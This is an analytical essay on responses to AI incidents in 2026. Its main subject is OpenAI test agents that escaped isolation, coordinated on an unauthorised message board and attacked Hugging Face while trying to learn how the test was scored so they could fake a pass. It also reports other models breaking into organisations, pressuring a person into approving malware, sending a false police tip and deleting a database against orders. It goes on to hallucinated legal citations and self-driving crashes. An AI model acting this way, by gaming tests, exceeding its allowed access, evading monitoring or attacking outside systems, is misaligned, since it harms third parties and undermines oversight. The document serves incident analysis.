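In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got onto the internet, shared what they found, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was used only for internal research.

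OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have grown out of an effort to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

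It is not obvious how to enter this in an accident record, but the attack was one incident, much as the three meltdowns at Fukushima can count as one accident, because the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, but a risk per agent estimated from their share would not reflect the danger that one agent recruits hundreds.

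Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so most of the evidence about how OpenAI responded comes from OpenAI itself.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving messages for one another in May. Late that month an internal team noticed the messages and internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using as a message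 board. Security staff took it offline the next day and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

This comes closer to treating the incident as a one-off than anything OpenAI did later. Staff fixed the failed service and restarted the tests within two days, as they might after any ordinary outage. But they may never have formed a view about whether the agents would do it again. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or realise what communication between agents could lead to. Warnings similarly failed to reach the right people before the Three Mile Island accident.

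The staff who noticed something in May and June had seen no serious harm come of it. This may have reassured them, as near misses reassured participants in Robin Dillon's experiments.

### What OpenAI said about a repeat

OpenAI presented the attack as something new. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes the company's early description of it as "an unprecedented cyber incident". In its August technical report, OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

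OpenAI came closest to calling the attack a fluke in the same report, where it attributed the agents' behaviour to "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It listed three: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own tasks.

OpenAI's own figures make that combination look less rare. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up on any of them. Some models had also learned during training to communicate through channels not intended for that, though OpenAI found few cases. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one.

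The three conditions also made one another more likely, which affects how often they will coincide. Suppose that each arises in one run in ten. If they are independent, all three occur together in one run in 1,000. But if an impossible task usually keeps an agent working, and an agent that keeps working usually finds the message board, all three occur together in almost one run in ten.

In a blog post published the same day as the report, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", meaning an incident short of catastrophe that could prompt action against larger risks. It warned that future incidents might not resemble this one and that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. A month later the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" on training again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. None of the four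 developers seems to have publicly claimed that a repeat was unlikely.

OpenAI also gave a fairly broad explanation. It blamed weaknesses in its security, training that had rewarded cheating, tests that ran without monitoring, and staff who had been slow to pass on warnings. A developer that blamed only the security of one service could have repaired that service and changed nothing else. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

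### Incidents that came to light later

The attack on Hugging Face was the first of these incidents to become public, but others had already happened. Most of the dates below come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | 18 September |
| Agents try to break into a Canadian government website (link to OpenAI unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
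| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part in it on 21 July |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October |

The Medicare portal held general figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 98 days after it happened and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

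Whether the July attack was the first of its kind depends on which incidents it is compared with. There were at least two earlier cases of AI agents breaking into outside organisations on their own, one at Google and one at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's description in August was narrower and covered only attacks by a group of agents. The distinction matters because hundreds of agents working together managed things that a single agent probably could not have done. But the narrower description also leaves out the cases that would have shown the July attack to be part of a series.

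OpenAI searched records of millions of model runs for signs of further misbehaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to favour openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

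The search was real, but outsiders could see only part of the result. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Independent researchers also announced cases before OpenAI did. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Associated Press reported it.

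A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so one that reports few may not have looked as hard. OpenAI's 80 or more cases therefore do not prove that its models are more dangerous than those of Meta, which has disclosed one.

### Two pauses and a delayed release

On 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it stopped the ExploitGym tests. Within five days it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its response had come at significant cost and had delayed its research, but gave no figure.

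The company also began to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. When a severe alert comes in, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It calculated that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a favourable test because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same attack, so it is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

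OpenAI also found that models in ExploitGym were less likely to attack the computer systems around them when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Even a reduction that large may not prevent a repeat as the number of runs grows, as the earlier calculations showed. Developers also deliberately remove such protections to test how dangerous a model can be.

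The new controls did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, 69 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and, around 25 September, paused training of its most capable models. Reuters attributed this second pause to the September incident, while an Associated Press story carried by KQED said it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer.

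During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, and the company fixed them. Training resumed on 1 October after about six days, this time without internet access. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

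The two pauses lasted about 20 days in total, and some smaller training continued during the first. NASA stopped flying shuttles for 32 months after Challenger. The comparison is rough, because an AI developer can lose customers to a competitor within weeks and NASA faced no such competition. Even so, the pauses were too short to look like an obvious overreaction to a series of break-ins.

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. This was probably its clearest sacrifice, since a company earns nothing from a model it isn't selling. But GPT-6.1 Astra had shown unauthorised behaviour, so OpenAI was responding to a current problem, which takes less foresight than preparing for a past one to recur.

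In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The evaluators can get access to source code, training data and unfinished models. If OpenAI gives them enough time and freedom, they could check the repairs that Wijk and his co-authors could not examine in August.

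### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, that its models had broken into three organisations. It had found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, Anthropic did the opposite of distancing through differencing by treating a rival's accident as a reason to check its own records.

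Anthropic's figures are unusual because they include the exposure as well as the number of incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. With the Jeffreys prior, and assuming that runs are alike and do not affect each other, the chance of at least one more incident in the next 141,000 runs is

1 − (1/2)^3.5 ≈ 0.91

If Anthropic removed 90 per cent of the risk, the chance would fall to about 28 per cent. But the runs were probably not alike. If a faulty set-up exposed only 1,000 of them to the internet, for example, the rate in those runs was 3 in 1,000, and the other 140,000 are weak evidence of what a model does when it can reach real targets.

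The incidents do seem to have involved a faulty set-up. Irregular, a start-up that runs security tests for AI developers, had been testing the models. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company. It blamed a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's tests that had accidentally given the model internet access. An Irregular spokesperson said this was the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's break-ins in May also happened during Irregular's tests.

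Each developer could describe its incident as a fault in one test, and that explanation was probably true. But several of the developers relied on the same contractor, so the incidents were less isolated than they sounded. A power company that finds a bad valve would similarly want to know who else had bought from the manufacturer.

Misconfiguration also explains only how the models reached real organisations, not why they attacked them. Anthropic's three cases have a fairly innocent explanation. The models had instructions to break into another machine in a fictional exercise, so they may have treated the real systems as part of it. If so, a correct set-up would remove most of the danger.

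Anthropic's later disclosures are harder to explain in this way. During the summer, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the company's Mythos 5 model on a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it "very difficult" to move the model away from the attack, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people. In the Philadelphia case, where the police system marked the tip as spam, the model had been assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on real web pages, so its access to the police website was not accidental.

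Anthropic responded to the Philadelphia incident by changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which treats the model as part of the problem. It also said its newer models were less prone to destructive actions like those of Mythos 5. That may be correct, but outsiders would need test results to judge it. The nuclear industry gave similar assurances when it said experts had already fixed the flaws in their estimates.

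Google confirmed its three break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, about four months after they happened. The late disclosure does not prove that Google ignored them, since a company could investigate thoroughly, repair the fault and tell only the victims. But if Google had published a warning about these tests in May, Anthropic and Meta might have checked theirs sooner.

### California's case against OpenAI

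On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the first state lawsuit over the attacks. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and not an isolated incident. He blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and cites more than 80 occasions on which the company allegedly lost control of its agents. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation.

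The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's complaint that the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

Nuclear officials preferred a local explanation after Fukushima, but OpenAI has a legal interest in a general one, because a problem that every developer shares is less obviously its own fault. Its broad account of the attack is therefore weaker evidence, since a developer that expects lawsuits may call an incident a warning for the whole industry whether or not its managers believe it. The general explanation also doesn't rule out Bonta's, since every major developer could have the same problem because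 all of them are in a hurry.

The two sides also differ over how OpenAI found out. Bonta says the company claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it found out from an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, which led it to contact Hugging Face the next day. In either case, OpenAI noticed at least six days after the attack ended.

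Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted every one of 80 incidents as a single violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants it to order the company to end the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost much more. No court has tested any of the allegations. In the week of the filing, Bonta repeated them in his newsletter, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

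### How the developers score

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked beyond a local fault | Yes, after the July attack | Partly | No, in its August disclosure | Unclear |
| Searched for further cases | Yes, though outsiders reported some first | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Accepted costly precautions | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kept them once attention fell | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |

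After July, OpenAI expected further incidents, looked for earlier ones, and twice stopped work that it badly wanted to do, so it does not seem to have dismissed the incident as a one-off. Its conduct in the weeks before the attack looks much more like dismissal, because staff saw agents evade their restrictions and let the tests continue.

Anthropic gets only partial credit for looking beyond a local fault because its first incidents involved a faulty test, while its later disclosures concerned the models' own behaviour. Its search is easier to assess than OpenAI's because Anthropic said how many runs it had reviewed and how many incidents it had found. The "unclear" ratings for Meta and Google should not count as failures, because neither company has been investigated in as much detail as OpenAI.

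### Other reasons for the response

A good score does not show that managers learned from the July attack, because they had other reasons to take the same steps. OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the attack and partly because of the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. It would presumably have taken some of these precautions even if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

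OpenAI was under outside pressure by August, when 15 states demanded explanations from it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served its subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI linked its November agreements to a promise of independent assessment it had made in an accord with the White House, and announced them the week California sued. A company under that much scrutiny might take the same steps even if its managers privately thought the attack was a fluke.

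Public scrutiny seems to have mattered. OpenAI did little about the warning signs its staff saw in May and June, when nobody outside the company knew of them, but did a great deal after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Google's incident stayed out of the news for four months, until a newspaper asked about it. But the July attack was also far more serious than the signs before it, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it, so publicity can't fully explain the company's response.

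It is hard to tell whether AI developers' concern would have faded without reminders, because they have not yet gone long without one. New disclosures came every few weeks between July and October, and OpenAI had another incident of its own in September. The shop owners of LaFollette would probably have kept their sandbags if the creek had flooded every month.

Only about four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the California suit. The homeowners in Gallagher's study and the coal mines in Madsen's took years to return to their old habits, so an observer would have rated either group highly after four months.

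## Have organisations that use AI prepared after the first failures?

Two kinds of AI failure have gone on long enough to show whether precautions last. Since at least 2023, lawyers have been filing papers that cite court cases invented by chatbots, and a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian in 2018. Law firms that use chatbots are a more direct guide to how organisations that use AI behave than the self-driving companies, which built the systems they put on the road.

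### The case of the invented cases

In early 2023 Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal precedents. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. It made up the cases he asked for. In March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. Schwartz had already looked for one himself and failed to find it, but he and a colleague stood by the cases until late May.

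In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel called the submission of fake cases an "unprecedented circumstance". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions. In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2023), the firm also called the situation unprecedented and said it had made a good-faith mistake in failing to believe that technology could invent cases. Schwartz, one of the two lawyers, testified that the possibility had never occurred to him, which made it a virgin risk for him.

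Castel also wrote that there was a "low likelihood" of these lawyers doing it again. This was a reasonable judgement because it concerned only them. They had suffered a great deal of embarrassing publicity, and their firm had already paid for a better research service and arranged training on AI. Castel did not predict that other lawyers would avoid the same mistake, and he chose the fine partly to deter them.

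Mata's case was the first to become famous, but other courts had faced the problem before Castel ruled. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. It includes an appeal that a court in Western Australia dismissed in May 2023, in which a man representing himself had cited authorities that did not exist, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Lawyers had long misquoted real cases, but the law professor Eugene Volokh told the Los Angeles Times that discussing a case that did not exist was "basically unheard of" until a few years ago (*How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should...*, 2026).

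The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2023 that the story would probably "inoculate" many lawyers against similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

### Publishers, courts and rules

The quickest and most durable repair came from the companies that publish American case law. Castel had attached one of the fake opinions to his own. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that the two main research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first imported its text, including links to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image that had no working links and could not be searched. By June 2026 only one other court had cited the fake case, in an order disciplining another lawyer. The two companies could make the repair for everyone because they controlled the databases that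 most lawyers use, whereas nobody had similar control over what more than a million American lawyers typed into chatbots.

Courts had to rely on rules, and they disagreed about whether new ones would help. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, has 145 entries that require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, verify the results, or both. Only five prohibit AI. The federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas drafted a rule under which everyone filing a document would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the court's chief judge, Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), explains that the court dropped the rule after many of the 13 public comments pointed out that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate papers. The court reminded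 lawyers of that duty instead.

The court made that decision after studying the danger, because it thought existing penalties were enough. But Elrod was writing because a lawyer had since sent her court a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. It is not clear that the abandoned rule would have stopped the lawyer, since someone who files a brief without reading the cases may also sign the certificate without checking the brief.

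At least one judge has dropped a precaution. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his order on AI after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. Florida added a precaution in May 2026. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing vouches that the authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. In another order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) said it preferred a single statewide approach over local rules that differed from place to place.

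### More use or less care?

By 10 October 2026 Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, found that 885 of the American cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of cases involving lawyers rose steeply.

| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
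| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

These numbers could have risen even if lawyers had become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs one year and leave 100 unchecked, then file 10,000 the next year and leave 300 unchecked. The share of unchecked briefs falls from 10 to 3 per cent, but their number triples. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers draft with AI, so nobody can calculate the real share. For growth in use alone to explain the rise between 2024 and 2025, use would have had to grow about 15-fold, which seems too much, but judges and opposing lawyers had also begun to look for fakes. They still miss some. In the custody dispute over a dog that gave the Los Angeles Times its headline, the opposing law firm repeated two invented citations, and a judge signed an order containing them.

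Growth in use can explain the rise in cases, but not why a lawyer in 2026 would still file a brief without checking it, when looking up a case takes a few minutes. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. The clerk's discovery was a near miss, and the lawyer seems to have treated it as a fault in that one draft.

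Some lawyers may have learned too narrow a lesson from Mata. Elrod writes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than invented cases. A lawyer who only checks that a case exists will not catch them. Invented cases are still common, however. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts...* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were citations of non-existent cases and 20 per cent were false quotations.

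Lawyers who respond to the first failures by replacing general-purpose chatbots with AI tools made for legal research can still get false information. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools produced it 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing a non-existent precedent and statements from fictitious people, after a law clerk had used AI to draft it. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the judge's court called the errors "clerical" and said they had not affected its reasoning. The appeals court, which had earlier decided against a rule on AI, disagreed and gave the case to another judge in October 2026.

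Courts debated Mata, wrote rules and fined people, so the legal profession as a whole did not treat the case as a one-off. Many individual lawyers still behaved as if the warning did not apply to them. Experiments by Barron and colleagues suggest one reason. People who had repeatedly taken a risk without harm before being warned gave the warning less weight. A lawyer whose chatbot has produced ten good briefs may likewise discount a warning about the eleventh. The profession is also made up of many small firms, each of which can have its own first incident.

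### Tempe and its competitors

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The person behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

Uber stopped its road tests in every city. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test about a week later, and Uber closed its Arizona operation in May. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and drove slowly, in daylight and good weather. These precautions were expensive and addressed causes that investigators later confirmed. In 2020 Uber sold the self-driving business.

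Toyota and Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads, although Ducey had not suspended Uber's competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that good engineers should wait to see what they could learn from the accident. Other companies were quicker to point out how their technology differed from Uber's. Six days after the collision, John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, said he was confident that his company's technology could have handled the situation. Two days after that, Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published the results of a test in which his engineers ran their software on the police video of the crash. The software recognised Herzberg about one second before impact.

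One second was too little time to stop. The car was travelling at about 39 miles an hour, or 17 metres a second. Even if the brakes had acted at once and slowed it by 7 metres per second every second, it would still have hit her at about 17 miles an hour. She would have had a much better chance of surviving at that speed, so Shashua's evidence had some value, and he had at least offered a test that others could examine. But he and Krafcik both spoke before anyone had established the cause.

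The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The Board blamed the inattentive operator, Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight. A competitor with excellent sensors could still have had inattentive operators and no state oversight.

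### What Cruise had learned

The industry acted on the problem of inattentive operators. In 2019 Ford, General Motors and Toyota helped found a safety consortium, and its first guidance covered how companies should choose, train and supervise the operators in their test cars. By 2023 Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, was carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars with nobody behind the wheel.

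On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

In one respect this was a new kind of accident, because no self-driving car was known to have dragged someone while trying to park safely. But the software had misclassified an unusual situation and acted on the mistake, as the software in Tempe had. The car had no operator, so the lesson about supervising operators did not apply, although an attentive person in the driving seat would probably have noticed that somebody was under the car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. This change addressed the accident that had just happened,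 as the redesign of the shuttle's booster joint did after Challenger.

Cruise handled the aftermath worse than Uber had. California suspended its permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that its staff had shown regulators a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without pointing out the dragging. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber and Cruise, which each had a serious accident, left the business, while Waymo kept going. Such exits can make an industry safer even if no company learns anything, as with the rocket firms that go bankrupt.

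### Precautions against AI agents

When AI developers' agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, firms that used such agents had reasons to think the incidents did not concern them. There were real differences, since the agents had been taking tests, some had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' agents keep. A firm can check whether these differences apply to it by asking which step of the attack on Hugging Face could not happen on its own network. Fewer of them apply if its agent has internet access, a password for the customer database and a task it can't finish.

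Firms that use AI received plenty of advice. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), published in August, told technology managers to find out what an agent could do once connected to their business systems, and how fast they could stop it. It quotes an engineer who warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it. There is much less evidence that firms have followed such advice, and a company that sells monitoring software may overstate how many firms need it. A good survey would ask the same firms about their agents' permissions before and after July 2026, because firms that already restricted their agents had less to change.

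Replit, a company that builds on other companies' models, took a useful precaution after an earlier failure. In July 2025 its coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep the databases that agents experiment on separate from the live ones. Removing the agent's access to live databases protects other customers from the same accident whatever the model does next, so Replit didn't need to know why the model had disobeyed.

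Insurance may be getting less useful as a precaution. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some business policies. A firm that renews its policy without reading the exclusions could become less prepared, even if nobody there has decided that the danger is over.

### Do failures recur after the first report?

Public databases of AI incidents should show whether a new kind of failure tends to happen again. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to follow two kinds of failure over time. Incidents with self-driving cars came in waves of crisis and recovery. Deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's face or voice, rose to a higher level and stayed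 there.

Both kinds of failure recurred, but Abraham and colleagues could hardly have studied a kind that happened only once, so their results cannot show how often a failure is reported once and never again. Even for self-driving cars, they had only 75 incidents in more than ten years, and 57 per cent of months had none. A month or even half a year without an incident is therefore weak evidence that a problem has gone away.

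News coverage distorts the record in both directions. After a first incident makes headlines, reporters look for more, so a second and third may appear quickly even if the danger has not grown. Later, reporters lose interest. Suppose a failure happens 10 times one year and the press reports half the cases, then it happens 20 times the next year and the press reports a tenth. The number in the database will fall from five to two while the real number doubles. Reports can also arrive late. For self-driving cars the average delay was 170 days, and at that rate an AI failure at a bank in July 2026 would not appear until around the end of the year.

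Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for delays, publicity and growing use. For cars, they could compare their results with the collision reports that California requires, along with miles driven. No comparable record exists for most uses of AI. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of software on a website for programmers. Their statistical models were not good enough on their own, so they recommend that expert panels use the models to judge what stage a type of incident has reached.

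It is also unclear what counts as a repeat. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether the same failure in many deployments of one model is one incident or many. If a model makes the same mistake at 500 firms, that could count as one incident or 500.

### What deployers can see and fix

A deployer usually knows less about a failure than the developer does. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of trouble are often spread across several companies, and that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely used system for reporting near misses. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. A firm that relies on automated monitors could therefore miss many of its own failures, as well as those at other firms.

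Deployers also have weaker reasons to prepare. OpenAI faced a state lawsuit and demands from 15 states within months of the attack on Hugging Face, whereas in Vaquill AI's count, most cases involving lawyers had no recorded payment, and the median payment among the rest was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief properly takes two hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $600. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would be worth it only if it cut the chance of a fine by at least 20 percentage points. Lawyers can also lose clients or be suspended from practice, so checking is usually worth it, but those risks are easy to ignore while the chatbot saves time every day. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* adds that nobody collects the data that would show whether larger fines work.

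Deployers can seldom remove the cause of a failure, because only the developer can retrain the model, but they can often prevent the harm. A lawyer who reads every case before citing it will never file one that a chatbot invented, and this was already true in March 2023. Firms that use agents have a harder choice, because an agent without access to the live database can't do work that requires it.

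## How have the public and governments responded to AI incidents?

In August 2026 OpenAI described its agents' attack on Hugging Face as a "warning shot". For years, some people who worry about AI had predicted that the public and governments would explain such an event away, while others thought a visible failure would make regulation politically possible. Polls and official measures from the following months partly test both predictions.

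### Why a warning might fail

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and it threatened some users. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that it proposed marriage to a New York Times journalist, tried to break up his marriage, and tried to persuade another user that it was still 2022. One blog post was titled *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, but many people just found the chatbot funny.

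In his 2024 essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern Branwen looked back on the episode with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney and argued that there would be no warning shots about AI, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug. People who say they will worry once they see one are waiting for an event that convinces them, and they seldom say what it would be. A weak AI's attempts at manipulation will also look clumsy, as Sydney's threats did to people who knew it couldn't carry them out. Microsoft kept patching the chatbot, users made memes and songs about it, and later examples seemed familiar.

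According to Gwern, users later reported personas similar to Sydney in other companies' models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. He thinks those models picked up the persona from articles and posts about the original. If so, publicity about an AI incident, unlike publicity about a flood, can make a repeat more likely. But a model that plays Sydney when a user asks for Sydney by name is weak evidence of danger.

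Gwern's argument works best for incidents that do no harm. An incident like Three Mile Island, which did serious damage but fell far short of the catastrophe people feared, is harder to laugh at. People can also avoid the circularity by writing down in advance what would change their minds. Robin Dillon's experiments suggest that even a harmless event can work as a warning if people describe it as a disaster that almost happened.

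Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that only people who already understand what a disaster might mean will take it as a warning. Suppose an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment kills patients in several hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that they need to explain the danger before anything goes wrong.

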